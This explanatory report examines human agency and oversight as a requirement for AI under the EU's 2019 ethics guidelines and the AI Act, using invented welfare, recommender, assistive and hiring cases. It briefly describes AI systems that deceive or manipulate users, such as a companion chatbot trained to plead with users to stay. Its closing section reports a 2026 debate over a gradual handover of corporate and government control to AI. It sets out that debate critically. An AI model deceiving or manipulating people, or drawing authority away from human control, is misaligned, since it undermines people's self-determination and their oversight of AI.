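# Human agency and oversight as a design requirement for AI systems

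## What the requirement asks for and whom it protects

Human agency and oversight is the first of seven requirements for trustworthy artificial intelligence (AI) in the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019), written by a group of independent experts. Under this requirement, AI systems must leave people able to decide for themselves, and people must be able to supervise, correct and stop the systems. The guidelines are voluntary, but the European Union has since written much of their content into binding law, mainly the AI Act of 2024. Anyone who builds, buys or audits an AI system in Europe may therefore face the requirement as both an ethical standard and a legal duty.

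### The people and organisations involved

An invented case shows whom the requirement involves. A man applies to a public agency for help with his rent. The agency runs every application through an AI system, which compares the form with bank and housing records and sends a recommendation to a caseworker. The system recommends refusing his application because the records suggest that he lives with a partner whose income he left out. The caseworker, who has forty other files that day, reads the recommendation, finds nothing odd in it and signs. The man's refusal letter gives undeclared household income as the reason and does not mention the AI system.

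The man is the affected person because the decision is about him, and he never sees the system that shaped it. The caseworker is the overseer, the person assigned to check the system's outputs and to intervene. Rejecting the recommendation would have been an override. The company that developed the software is the provider, and the agency that uses it in its work is the deployer. One organisation can be both. artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 3* reproduces the AI Act's definition of a provider, which may be a public authority and may have someone else develop the software. An agency that commissions its own scoring tool and runs it under its own name can therefore have the provider's duties as well as the deployer's.

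So far the case has no user, meaning a person who uses an AI system for their own purposes. The caseworker uses the software in the everyday sense, but she uses it on the man's affairs, and he bears the consequences of her mistakes. He becomes a user that evening, when he asks a chatbot whether an appeal is worth the trouble. He needs honest advice from the chatbot that leaves the choice to him. From the agency, he needs a caseworker who actually considers his file and a way to contest the result.

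Foxglove, a British legal campaign group, spent three years finding out how the UK's Department for Work and Pensions scores benefit claimants for fraud risk. According to Foxglove's *We forced the DWP to explain its benefits fraud algorithm*, a human caseworker reviews every case without seeing the score, and caseworkers receive a random mix of high- and low-scoring cases. Foxglove could not prove that the algorithm decides anything about a claim. Hiding the score is a sensible precaution because it prevents caseworkers from deferring to it. But caseworkers who never see the scores also cannot notice if high scores fall disproportionately on disabled people, which was Foxglove's original worry, so someone else has to oversee the scoring.

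Outsiders can easily misjudge how the people affected by an AI system view it. The Max Planck Society's *Automatically disadvantaged?* (2025) describes surveys of more than 3,200 people in the United States and the UK about AI in benefit decisions. Benefit recipients were more sceptical of it than non-recipients, who overestimated how much recipients trust AI even when the researchers rewarded them for an accurate guess. If the engineers and managers responsible for a benefits system have never claimed a benefit, their sense of what claimants would accept is poor evidence.

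### What the 2019 guidelines contain

The High-Level Expert Group on Artificial Intelligence, whose members the European Commission appointed in 2018, wrote the guidelines. It released a first version, the *Draft Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy AI* (2018), for comment on 18 December. The draft was a working document, and members remained free to hold their own positions on specific points. The Commission counted more than 500 comments on it. The group delivered a revised text in March 2019 and presented the guidelines on 8 April. The Commission's *Building Trust in Human-Centric Artificial Intelligence* (2019), the communication that took up the guidelines, reported that stakeholders had on the whole welcomed the practical nature of the guidance.

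The expert group defined trustworthy AI as lawful, ethical and robust. The guidelines have three layers, ordered from abstract to concrete. The first consists of four ethical principles: respect for human autonomy, prevention of harm, fairness, and explicability (roughly, that people can find out how a system works and why it produced a given result). The group derived the seven requirements from these principles: human agency and oversight, technical robustness and safety, privacy and data governance, transparency, non-discrimination, societal and environmental well-being, and accountability. The last layer is a list of questions practitioners can use to check a system. Human agency and oversight is listed first, but the group considered all seven requirements equally important.

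The requirement rests on respect for human autonomy. People who deal with AI systems should keep their self-determination, meaning the ability to form their own aims and act on them, with real options and without hidden or coercive control by others. A system is rarely justified in deceiving people or herding them towards a choice.

The group divided the requirement into three parts, beginning with fundamental rights. If a system could harm these rights, the organisation responsible should assess the risk before development starts, and ask whether it can reduce the risk or justify it in a democratic society. The organisation should also give outsiders a way to report problems. In the rent case, such an assessment might have shown early on that the software mistakes flatmates for couples.

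The next part, human agency, means that users should get the knowledge and tools to understand a system reasonably well and, where possible, to challenge it. The group also included the right not to be subject to a solely automated decision, which in data protection law is a decision made about a person without meaningful human involvement.

Human oversight means that people monitor an AI system and intervene when needed to reduce the harm it may do. The group named three models of oversight. In human-in-the-loop, a person can step into each decision; in human-on-the-loop, a person watches the running system; and in human-in-command, a person controls the system's whole activity, including whether to use it at all. The group added that, other things being equal, the less oversight people can exercise over a system, the more testing and the stricter governance it needs.

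The part on human agency fits the rent case badly because most of it concerns users. People can only understand and question a system they know about, and the man with the refusal letter does not know there is a system. His main protection in that part is the right concerning automated decisions. The group wrote of effects on "users" there too, although the people who need the right are mostly affected persons. Someone who applies the guidelines word for word could therefore protect users thoroughly and overlook everyone else the system affects.

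### Why agency and oversight need separate checks

Because the two share a heading, it is tempting to treat oversight as the way to deliver agency. In practice they come apart.

A companion chatbot can manipulate its users even when people supervise it about as closely as possible. Its provider might pay reviewers to read every conversation and cut the system off when they find threats or false medical claims. But the provider might also train the chatbot to keep conversations going, so that it answers every goodbye with a plea to stay, and never tell the reviewers to look for this. Hiring more reviewers would not help while they all use the same checklist and work for a company that earns money from long conversations.

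A spelling checker, by contrast, underlines a word, and the writer changes it or leaves it. No one monitors the program as it runs, and the writer is as free as before. Plenty of software is like this, and according to the European Commission's *AI Act* overview page, most AI systems pose limited to no risk. Adding an overseer to the spelling checker would do harm if it meant a stranger read people's letters.

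In the guidelines, the expert group valued oversight as a means, because it helps keep a system from undermining human autonomy or causing other harm. Self-determination can also be protected in other ways. The provider of the chatbot could stop training it to plead, or legislators could ban the practice. Oversight also has uses that have little to do with self-determination, such as when an operator watches an AI controller in a chemical plant to prevent an explosion.

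The rent case involves both human agency and oversight, and either can fail alone. If the caseworker studies each file and overrides the system whenever the evidence is thin, the oversight is sound, but the man still cannot decide sensibly whether to appeal when the letter hides how the agency reached its decision. If the letter is clear and the appeal is easy but the caseworker signs whatever appears on her screen, he can act, but only after the refusal, when the rent is already due. A designer therefore needs separate evidence for each, because a log of overrides does not show whether people can make up their own minds, and a survey of contented users does not establish that anyone could stop the system.

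### How the requirement reached the law

The legal idea is four decades older than the guidelines. The French Senate adopted the final text of a bill on computing, files and liberties on 21 December 1977 (Sénat, *Projet de loi relatif à l'informatique, aux fichiers et aux libertés*, 1977). The bill became the law of 6 January 1978 and was fully in force from 1 January 1980, according to the *1er rapport annuel 1978-1980* (1980) of the CNIL, the data protection authority that the law created.

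Article 2 of the French text barred courts from using an automated profile of a person as a basis for any decision that involved judging that person's conduct. Public authorities and private bodies could use such a profile in these decisions, but not as the only basis. Article 3 gave everyone the right to know and contest the data and reasoning used in automated processing when others used the results against them.

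The word "only" has mattered a great deal. French legislators barred judges from using the profile at all, but let officials and companies use it as long as it was not the only basis for a decision, a condition that a person's signature can satisfy. The refusal of the rent claim would probably have been allowed in 1978 because a caseworker signed it. It might also have been allowed because a mismatch between a form and a housing record is hardly a profile of anyone's personality.

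European law adopted the core of the rule and widened it. The Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right not to be subject to significant decisions based solely on automated evaluation of personal aspects such as creditworthiness or conduct. The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, extends the right to any solely automated decision with legal or similarly significant effects, subject to exceptions. Under the GDPR, the agency could no longer avoid the rule on the grounds that its decision was based on a mismatched record rather than an evaluation of personal aspects. The caseworker's signature might still take the decision outside the rule, but only if the caseworker's part counted as meaningful human involvement. That requires someone who has the authority, information and time to change the outcome and who actually considers the case.

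The 2019 guidelines covered issues that data protection law had mostly left out, such as manipulation of users and the supervision of systems that make no decisions about individuals. From June to December 2019, organisations tested a draft list for assessing systems against the guidelines and gave feedback through a survey and interviews. More than 350 stakeholders took part, according to the European Commission's web page *Assessment List for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence (ALTAI)* (2020). The expert group presented the revised list on 17 July 2020. It is a self-assessment for developers and deployers, who face no penalty for poor results.

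The AI Act introduced penalties. Most regulators around the world had settled for ethics guidelines and recommendations, but the EU chose binding rules, as the group's former coordinator notes (Smuha, in *Introductory Note to Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council*). The Act has been in force since 1 August 2024. It shares some of the guidelines' vocabulary, and its opening recital lists the uptake of "human centric and trustworthy" AI among the law's purposes (Council of the European Union, 2024). In an example much like the rent case, the European Commission explains that the Act is needed because it is often impossible to find out why a system produced a result, which makes it hard to tell whether the system unfairly disadvantaged someone who applied for a public benefit.

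The legislators split the requirement in two. The agency half survives mainly as a short list of prohibitions that apply to every AI system, including bans on harmful manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people. The oversight half became Article 14 of the Act, which obliges providers to build high-risk systems so that people can effectively oversee them. High-risk systems are those in categories for which the Act requires human oversight and other safeguards, such as systems that assess eligibility for public benefits. The Act contains no general duty to help users decide well, so the voluntary guidelines still go further than the law on that point.

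### When the duties begin

The two halves also start at different times. In July 2026 the EU postponed the rules for high-risk systems through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). The recitals give the reasons: the technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities that are to enforce the rules. The original general date was 2 August 2026. The current dates are these:

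| Date | What applies |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | The original prohibitions, including harmful manipulation |
| 2 December 2027 | Human oversight and the other high-risk duties for the uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment, credit scoring and public benefits |
| 2 August 2028 | The same duties for AI in regulated products under Annex I |
| 2 August 2030 | Final deadline for high-risk systems intended for public authorities that were already on the market |

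Under the last row, a high-risk system that is on the market before its starting date falls under the Act only if its design later changes significantly. The date of the first unit counts, so a provider can keep selling units of the same model without new obligations as long as the design stays the same. The grace period ends by 2030 for the rent agency, but there is no final deadline for a bank that buys an unchanged credit-scoring model. This gives providers a reason to launch early and then leave the design unchanged.

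The European Parliament and Council also made exceptions for products. They moved machinery out of the Act's main regime, and the Commission must add equivalent requirements to the machinery rules, to apply by 2 August 2028. For other regulated products, the Commission may limit particular duties, including human oversight, where product law already protects people at least as well.

The GDPR's rule on solely automated decisions and the Act's prohibitions apply in the meantime, so a deployer who waits until December 2027 to consider the caseworker's role may already be breaking the law.

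### The order of the work

Anyone designing or judging a system should first ask whose self-determination it limits, if anyone's. They should then establish which duties follow from fundamental rights law and from the rules on automated decisions. They should choose between the three oversight models last, because the choice depends on how much is at stake and for whom.

For the chosen oversight model to work in practice, overseers need authority, information and time. They also need help resisting automation bias, the tendency to accept a system's output without adequate checking, even when there are signs that it is wrong. AI agents require different arrangements because they carry out long tasks with more steps than anyone can check.

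Oversight alone is not enough, so the designer must also protect the agency of users who rely on AI for their own decisions, and give affected people a way to contest a deployer's decisions about them. The last step is to test whether overseers catch the errors they are meant to catch. If they do not, and redesign does not fix the problem, the deployer should not use the system.

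## Judging whether a system limits a person's self-determination

The expert group wrote in the 2019 guidelines that people who deal with AI systems must keep "full and effective self-determination", and that the systems should not "unjustifiably subordinate, coerce, deceive, manipulate, condition or herd" them. The group did not define the six verbs. These invented examples show roughly what each one covers:

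| Verb | Example |
|---|---|
| Subordinate | A warehouse system times every task and issues the next order, and workers have no way to question it |
| Coerce | A delivery app suspends couriers who turn down jobs |
| Deceive | A hotel chatbot claims that one room is left when thirty are empty |
| Manipulate | A betting app sends customers a bonus offer just after a heavy loss |
| Condition | A game gives out rewards at unpredictable moments until players open it without deciding to |
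| Herd | A shopping assistant puts the same product first for everybody, and most customers buy it without looking further |

The verbs overlap, but deception and manipulation are worth distinguishing because designers often defend a system by pointing out that everything it tells people is true. The betting offer is genuine, but it works because it arrives when the customer is least able to judge it. Coercion differs from both because the courier understands the situation and still cannot afford to refuse.

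"Unjustifiably" applies to all six verbs, and without it the sentence would forbid some useful systems. An automatic brake overrides the driver. An evacuation system herds a crowd towards the safe exits, and an app for people who fear spiders conditions them, at their own request, to stay calm. UPC, the technical university of Catalonia, leaves the word out of its ethics guidance, which says AI systems must not subordinate, coerce, deceive or manipulate people and should not create attachment. That rule is easier to apply, but read literally it would forbid the brake. Including the word means judging both whether the system limits someone's self-determination and whether the limit is justified. It helps to make these judgments separately, because a good purpose can make the limit easy to overlook.

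### What self-determination consists of

Philosophers usually call self-determination "autonomy". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* distinguishes personal autonomy, which people can have in any part of their lives, from Immanuel Kant's moral autonomy, the capacity to impose the moral law on oneself. The guidelines are about personal autonomy, and philosophers have given several accounts of what it requires.

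Harry Frankfurt, in *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), began with the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A smoker may want a cigarette and also want to be rid of the craving. Frankfurt used the term "second-order volition" for wanting a particular desire to move you to act. On his account, people have free will when they act on the desires they want to act on. The unwilling addict in his example takes the drug but hates wanting it, so his will is not free. Course notes from Pomona College also quote the point that people can feel the lack of this freedom when they realise their will matches their second-order volitions only by luck.

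Frankfurt looked at how a person's desires fit together, not where they came from, so a prisoner skilfully trained to love his cell would pass his test. Gerald Dworkin, in *The Theory and Practice of Autonomy* (1988), therefore also considered how those desires were formed. Vice (1999), in *Personal Autonomy*, sets out the two conditions of Dworkin's account. People must identify with their beliefs, desires and values after reflecting on them critically (authenticity), and nothing may have influenced that reflection in a way that makes it alien to them (procedural independence). According to the Routledge Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy, ethical*, manipulation, coercion and unacceptable social conditioning all destroy procedural independence, but anyone who holds such a view must still explain what counts as each. This gap is serious for AI, because arguments about personalised feeds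 are usually about whether they manipulate people. Vice thinks the account fails for another reason, arguing that someone can meet both conditions and still lack autonomy.

A person can reflect freely and still have nothing worth choosing. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz set three conditions for autonomy: the mental abilities to form plans and carry them out, an adequate range of options, and independence from coercion and manipulation by others. He gave two examples of an inadequate range. A man has fallen into a pit where he has enough food but can choose only when to eat, when to sleep and whether to scratch his ear. A woman shares a small island with a fierce animal that hunts her, so everything she does is about staying alive. Raz held that neither is autonomous, even though both have a sound mind and no human being controls them, because the man has only trivial choices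 and the woman has only desperate ones.

Relational accounts of autonomy grew out of the criticism that other philosophers had pictured people deciding alone. Catriona Mackenzie and Natalie Stoljar collected several of these accounts in *Relational Autonomy* (2000). People learn to make decisions from parents, friends and teachers, and they continue to need others who take what they say seriously. Some relational philosophers see relationships as causes that strengthen or weaken autonomy. Others consider social standing part of autonomy itself, so a person who must ask permission for everything lacks autonomy even if they are content. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers have mostly answered the criticism by arguing that social ties and autonomy need not conflict.

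The accounts can disagree about a single system. Imagine a budgeting app that learns a woman's spending habits and blocks purchases it classes as unnecessary. Her husband suggested it, he gets a message about every blocked purchase, and only he can lift a block. She is glad to have the app because she used to overspend and wanted to stop. On Frankfurt's account, the app makes her freer because it helps her act on the desire she wants to act on. Dworkin would ask how she came to agree, and whether her husband had spent years telling her she was hopeless with money. Under Raz's conditions, it matters what she can still buy and whether she could afford to leave. Philosophers who count social standing as part of autonomy would object even if she agreed freely and had a generous budget, because an adult has to ask another adult for permission to spend.

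The disagreement helps a provider decide what evidence to collect. A survey of satisfied customers would provide evidence relevant to Frankfurt's account but hardly any relevant to the others. The useful evidence in this case is in the settings, which show who can lift a block and whether the wife can remove her husband from the account.

### Informational self-determination

In 1983 West Germany was about to hold a census with compulsory questions about housing, work, education and religious membership, and a fine for anyone who did not answer. Several citizens challenged the census law. The Federal Constitutional Court's *Judgment of the First Senate of 15 December 1983* (1983) recognised a right to "informational self-determination", which in principle lets individuals decide whether their personal data is disclosed and how it is used. The court derived this right from the constitution's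 protection of human dignity and the free development of personality.

The judges reasoned that computers now allowed an authority to keep data indefinitely, retrieve it in seconds and combine it with other files into a nearly complete profile, which the person could not adequately check. Self-determination, they held, requires that people be free to decide on an action and actually able to carry it out. People who cannot tell who knows what about them are less free in both respects. If they fear that someone will record and keep any unusual behaviour, they will try not to stand out. Someone who expects the authorities to record who attends a demonstration may stay at home. The judges regarded this as a loss to the public too, because a democracy depends on citizens who take part.

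In this argument, the uncertainty alone is enough to limit a person's self-determination, even if nobody has threatened them, tricked them or made a decision about them. A designer who looks only at a system's outputs will therefore miss this effect, which can arise merely because people know that the system collects data. The judges also rejected the idea that some data is too trivial to matter, because its importance depends on what someone can link it to and use it for.

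Because people live in a community, they must accept restrictions on this right that serve an overriding public interest, provided that a clear law sets them out, they go no further than necessary, and organisational and procedural safeguards are in place. On this basis the court upheld most of the census, but it struck down the provisions that let authorities compare the answers with the local civil registers and transfer individual records to other authorities for their own work.

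### Four questions to ask about a system

Taken together, the accounts suggest four things to check:

1. Does the system remove options?
2. Does it settle something important about people without hearing them?
3. Does it influence them in ways they would reject if they saw them?
4. Does it wear down their ability to decide without it?

Philosophers have not agreed on one account of self-determination, so asking all four questions is safer than choosing one. A "yes" to any of them shows that the system limits a person's self-determination, and that limit then needs a justification.

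An assessor can find out whether a system removes options by comparing what people can do now, and how much effort it takes, with what they could do before the system was introduced. If an agency closes its counters and leaves claimants a chatbot and a telephone line with a two-hour wait, only those with two hours to spare can still speak to someone. The number of options is a poor measure of self-determination. An app with forty colour schemes and no way to delete an account leaves its users in something like the position of Raz's man in the pit, who has only trivial choices.

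Decisions about income, housing, work, education, health or liberty clearly count as important. Hearing people means letting them put their side, before the decision takes effect, to someone who can change it. An agency does not hear a person merely by collecting data about them, even a great deal of it. Whether people are heard is a wider question than the legal one of whether a decision was solely automated, because a caseworker can be fully involved in a decision without ever asking the person anything.

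To judge a system's influence, a designer can describe in one plain sentence how the system gets people to do things, show the sentence to a sample of them and ask whether they mind. People would object to "We send you offers when you have just lost money", but they would probably accept "We remind you to take your tablets at the time you chose". The designer is testing for approval, regardless of whether the influence would still work after people had read the sentence. A default setting often works on people who know all about it, and they may be happy with it. A harder problem, which Dworkin saw in Frankfurt's account, is that long use may itself have produced the approval. The sample should therefore include new users and people who have stopped using the system.

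The easiest way to see whether a system wears down people's ability to decide is to take the system away for a while. Some loss of skill is harmless, such as getting worse at long division, but it becomes serious when people need the skill to judge the system's advice or to stop using the system. CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest* describes researchers' fear that people will hand over one task after another until they are only thoughtless "approvers". People in that position could still formally refuse what the system recommends, but they would no longer have a basis for doing so.

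### Deciding whether a limit is justified

Most people agree that autonomy deserves respect, but it is far from obvious how much it should weigh against other values, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy* points out. People defending a system most often give two kinds of reason.

One factor is consent, which counts for a lot when people understand what they are agreeing to, could refuse without serious loss and can change their minds later, but for little when a tenant, an employee or a benefit claimant has to accept the system to get a home, a wage or a payment. Consent also covers only the person who gives it, so a man who lets an AI assistant read all his messages does not have the consent of the people who wrote to him.

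Protecting other people can also be a reason to limit a person's options. A court may order a convicted drunk driver to use a car that will not start until the driver passes a breath test. This removes an option and the driver may resent it, but other road users have a strong claim to protection.

Such reasons justify a limit only if it is proportionate, meaning that it serves its purpose, no milder measure would work about as well, and the gain is worth what people lose. The breath-test device easily meets these conditions. If the manufacturer also sent the driver's location to an insurer, that function would fail, because it does nothing to keep a drunk person from driving. It is best to assess a system one function at a time, since a justified function often comes bundled with an unjustified one.

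### A welfare fraud score

Suppose an agency gives every benefit claimant a fraud risk score and investigates those who score highest. How much this limits their self-determination depends on what the agency does during the investigation. If it stops payments until the investigation ends, it directly removes options, because a claimant without money cannot pay rent, whereas asking only for a recent payslip takes an hour of the claimant's time.

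The score also determines who comes under suspicion. Claimants have no say in that and can respond only later, if at all. Having an investigator visit their home and read months of their bank statements affects a person significantly, whatever the result. This is true even if the agency considers the investigation only a step towards a decision.

A fraud score is not designed to influence claimants, but the reasoning in the census judgment suggests that it may. A woman who has heard that the agency looks for undeclared partners, and does not know what data it uses, may stop letting a friend stay overnight or decide not to claim at all. She is entitled to have the friend stay and to claim, and no one has told her otherwise. The score does little to wear down her ability to decide beyond what the agency's other demands already do.

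Consent cannot justify the score, because people who need the money cannot refuse. Protecting public funds, and the other people who depend on them, is a legitimate aim, so the question is whether the score is a proportionate way to pursue it. In an invented example, 1,000 of 100,000 claimants commit fraud. The agency investigates the 5,000 claimants with the highest scores and finds 500 who committed fraud. Choosing 5,000 people at random would have found about 50, so the score is ten times as good as chance. Yet nine in ten of the people investigated, 4,500 in all, have done nothing wrong.

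Both figures are needed. The first suggests that the score serves its purpose. The second shows that nine in ten people with high scores are honest, so the agency must be able to defend whatever it does to them. It can defend asking for a payslip, but not stopping payments.

The data needs a separate check. According to the Federal Constitutional Court, a state that compels people to hand over personal data must specify its purpose and use it only for purposes laid down by law. This rule binds German authorities, but it is a good design rule elsewhere too. If the agency feeds health or school records into the score because they improve its accuracy, it does much the same thing as the census law did with the civil registers.

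### A recommender tuned for time spent

A video app chooses each next video by predicting which one will keep the viewer watching longest. Viewers can still search for every video, so the app does not remove options in any ordinary sense, and it does not decide anything important about them. However, it may decide something important about the people who make the videos, and a review that covers only viewers would miss this. Video makers can lose their income overnight when the ranking changes, and they often have nobody to ask about it.

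For viewers the main issue is influence. The app learns from what people do, so in Frankfurt's terms it measures the desires they act on and has no information about which desires they want to act on. An unwilling addict does the same things as a willing one. If a woman planned to stop watching at eleven and is still watching at one, her data look the same as those of a very satisfied viewer.

People do give researchers flattering answers, such as saying they would rather be reading, so a defender of the app could argue that their viewing is better evidence of what they prefer. That argument does not explain the viewers who set themselves a time limit and then break it night after night, since setting a limit is behaviour too. The defender could also say that novelists and television producers have always tried to hold an audience, but a novelist writes one book for everybody and cannot rewrite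 the next page for a reader who is about to put it down.

A plain description of what this app does would be something like "We pick whatever will keep you here longest, even after you meant to stop." The recommender can limit the self-determination of viewers who object to this while hardly affecting that of viewers who don't mind, so an average satisfaction score is nearly useless. Using the app may also weaken people's ability to choose for themselves, if they come to open it without a purpose and watch whatever it plays.

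Accepting the terms of service is poor evidence of consent, because the terms seldom describe the mechanism in a way that people would recognise. Tuning the system for time spent does not protect other people. It earns the company money, but the company could earn money in ways that restrict viewers less. It could ask viewers the next morning whether they were glad they had watched and train the system on their answers, or let them choose a stopping time and turn off autoplay after it. Until the company does something like this, the limit on unwilling viewers has no good justification.

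### An assistive device that acts for a disabled person

The third case, unlike the first two, suggests that a machine can make a person freer by doing more by itself. A woman paralysed from the neck down controls a robotic arm with her eyes. She looks at a cup and then at her mouth, and the device works out the grip, the path and the speed. It also predicts sentences from a few letters she selects and speaks them aloud.

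The device gives her more options. Before she had it, she could drink only when a carer was in the room, and a conversation had usually moved on by the time she had spelled out a reply. If a cautious designer made her approve every movement of the arm, and a meal took 150 movements at four seconds per approval, she would spend ten minutes of every meal approving. She would make far more decisions than before but have less control over her life, because approving would take time and effort away from the things she wanted to do. The number of decisions people make themselves is therefore a bad measure of self-determination. It matters more whose aims the device serves and whether she can redirect or stop it.

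Her almost complete dependence on the device does not mean that it fails the test of whether she can decide without it. Her illness took away her movement and speech, and the device has not weakened her ability to know what she wants. Her life with the device should be compared with her life without it, not with the life of someone who can move and speak. Relational accounts help here because they treat dependence as normal, since everyone relies on other people to carry out their plans. She has exchanged some reliance on carers for reliance on a machine that is available when she wants it. Whether she gains overall also depends on whether the carers' visits gave her company as well as help.

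Asking these questions still reveals faults that a designer should fix. If a doctor asks whether she wants to continue a treatment and the device speaks a predicted "yes" before she has finished, it has made an important decision without hearing her answer. The device should wait for her confirmation in such cases, though it need not when she asks for the salt. The prediction may also make her sound politer than she intends, and she would surely object if she found that her complaints kept coming out as requests. The provider can also change how the arm behaves with an update or switch it off when a subscription lapses, which gives it a power over her that no user of a spelling checker would recognise.

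A user's consent justifies a great deal, provided it is really hers. If her family or an insurer sets her robotic arm not to pour wine, or her wheelchair not to leave her street, the devices serve their aims rather than hers. They may have good reasons, but they would have to give them, as they would for locking a door.

### Self-determination as a society

Under the guidelines, people should also be able to take part in the democratic process, so the subject also includes a society's control over its own future. In November 2026, the leaders of several AI companies argued publicly about whether people should ever hand decisions to superintelligent AI (systems far more capable than any human).

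The dispute reached a critical point on 25 November, when the news site Axios published *Rival AI leaders push back against Anthropic vision of surrendering human agency* (Mills, 2026). Citing people familiar with internal discussions, Mills reported that some employees of the AI company Anthropic think humanity will, and in many cases should, hand authority to such systems. The argument, which resembles the one for the robotic arm, is that once AI can demonstrably cure diseases or prevent disasters better than any person, refusing to give it control becomes irrational or even unethical, just as human driving would be hard to defend once self-driving cars were clearly safer. Mills attributed this thinking to "Amodei and others". In a February interview, Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, had spoken of wanting to give AI the decisions on which lives and safety depend, but had also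 said that in many cases people would want to stay in charge even if they decide worse. An Anthropic spokesperson told Axios that Amodei has often advocated human control of AI and that the company trains its model Claude not to undermine human oversight.

Executives at rival companies had been arguing against a handover without naming Anthropic. Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote on 22 November that "we should not be okay with a 'handover' of society to AI". Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it is "a terrible sales pitch" if curing cancer means that people lose all control and voice in the future, as quoted in The Straits Times' *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ free will to AI*.

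Amodei replied on the day the article appeared, and called it absurd to suggest that he wanted people to surrender their free will. His post, printed in full in NDTV Profit's *Dario Amodei Calls 'Human Free Will' Claims About AI 'Absurd'*, separates governing from doing tasks. On governing, he argued that defenders of autocracy have always promised faster and better decisions, and that even if they were right, society should "never sacrifice legitimacy or self-determination at the altar of efficiency or security". He held that this applies word for word to government by AI.

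Anthropic's CEO said he had mixed views on automating tasks such as driving, designing cancer drugs and writing software, according to Castro (2026), in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*. He said automation will save many lives, but saw reasons to limit it where AI builds its own successors without meaningful supervision, where it destroys jobs faster than people can adapt, where nobody can yet trust its work on AI safety, and where people would rather do the task themselves. He also accused unnamed rivals of repeating slogans about human control while selling much the same products.

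None of the named executives defends government by AI. In *Being Against Handoverism*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz found Amodei's reply consistent with his earlier public statements. Amodei did not mention the February interview, but the two can be reconciled because driving is a safety-critical task. His denial does not settle what his colleagues believe in private.

A harder question is whether people will keep governing while AI systems do the tasks. In an October lecture at Harvard, Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, described a "silent consensus" in the industry that AI will end up running companies and governments. The Harvard Crimson's *OpenAI Executive Dean Ball Rejects “Silent Consensus” That AI Will Sideline Humans* (2026) reports that he despises the idea and thinks people accept it because it seems inevitable, not because they find it good. The essay version, OpenAI's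 *The Silent Consensus*, gives his own views, not the company's, and describes how this could happen. A company's AI systems do its research, negotiate its contracts and allocate its capital better than people can, even people with AI to help them. Human managers only slow the company down, so its owners have a strong incentive to hand over control. Competitors do the same, and the market gradually stops serving what people want.

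Each step in that story automates a task, and nobody votes to be governed by AI. Amodei's distinction would not prevent this unless someone also limited how many tasks companies hand over to AI, and he has said that such limits may be needed in some areas. Ball, who is more hopeful about the pace, argues that if believers in the silent consensus had heard today's AI described five or ten years ago, they would have predicted far more unemployment than there is. That is some evidence against a rapid collapse, though people can keep their jobs and still lose control of decisions, and Ball accepts that he may be wrong. Mowshowitz is more pessimistic. Apart from not building superintelligent AI, he knows of no stable plan at any company for keeping people in charge of it.

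The comparison with the robotic arm does not hold for consent. The woman chose her device and can switch it off. A society can agree to hand over its government only through a political procedure, in which those who vote for the handover also decide for those who vote against it and those too young to vote. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody can be free to sell himself into slavery, because the sale ends the freedom that was supposed to justify it. A permanent handover of government would have the same defect even if a majority wanted it.

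So far there is little sign that anyone has been asked to consent to AI rule. *Handing over humanity* (Teslo, 2026) quotes an employee of a large AI company who expects AI to rule over people and says of this, "It's not my preferred outcome." The employee sounds resigned to that outcome, which is different from consenting to it. A public body that is thinking of giving a function to AI can make a more modest check now. It can ask whether its staff could still do the work if the system were gone next month, and whether a vote could remove the system.

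## Judging whether fundamental rights law and the rules on automated decisions apply

A system may limit people's self-determination and still be lawful, while one that hardly limits anyone may be unlawful, for instance because its owner keeps personal data for too long. A separate legal assessment is therefore needed to establish which fundamental rights the system affects, whether the interference is justified, whether a person really makes the decisions, and whether the AI Act classes the system as high-risk.

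In a hypothetical case, a logistics company advertises twenty jobs for warehouse supervisors and receives 2,000 applications. An AI tool compares each CV with those of supervisors who got good appraisals, gives it a score from 0 to 100 and ranks the applicants by score. A recruiter reads the top 100 CVs, interviews 60 people and hires 20. She could open the other 1,900 CVs but has no time to, and after two weeks the software rejects those applicants by email. The company calls the tool decision support and points out that a human makes every hire.

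### The rights at stake

The Charter of Fundamental Rights of the European Union contains the rights that matter most here: human dignity (Article 1), private life (Article 7), protection of personal data (Article 8), non-discrimination (Article 21), and an effective remedy and a fair trial (Article 47). The Charter binds EU institutions, and member states when they implement EU law. For private companies, the same rights mostly apply through legislation such as the GDPR and the equality directives. The Court of Justice of the European Union has sometimes applied the Charter directly to disputes between private parties. In 2018 it allowed a woman to rely on the Charter's ban on discrimination in a case against a church organisation that had not invited her to a job interview.

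Data protection is the simplest right to check, because every CV contains personal data. The company needs a legal basis for scoring applicants and must tell them about the scoring. Before the scoring starts, it must also carry out a data protection impact assessment, a written study of the risks to people. Article 35 of the GDPR requires one for systematic and extensive automated evaluation of people that leads to significant decisions, even if a human takes the final decision.

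Discrimination takes more work to assess. Suppose 800 of the applicants are women and 1,200 are men, and the top 100 consists of 20 women and 80 men. The recruiter then reads the CV of one woman in 40 and one man in 15. The tool has no field for sex, but it marks down applicants with gaps in employment, and more of the women took time off to raise children. Under EU equality law this is indirect discrimination unless the company can show that the criterion serves a legitimate aim and is appropriate and necessary. That would be hard to show, because the appraisals used to build the tool may reflect little more than which employees the previous managers liked.

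In September 2026, Spain's data protection authority, the AEPD, warned a company that planned to use a tool of this kind to score and rank CVs for hiring and internal moves, according to Europa Press' *La AEPD avisa que el uso de la IA en el análisis*. The company had assured the AEPD that the tool did not analyse sensitive characteristics and underwent periodic audits, as Mondaq's *AEPD Warns On Use Of AI In Recruitment* reports. In guidance published on 7 October, the AEPD explained why such assurances are not enough. Employers must look for variables that stand in for sensitive characteristics, and they must document their audits so that others can verify them. They also remain responsible for a tool that another company in their group developed.

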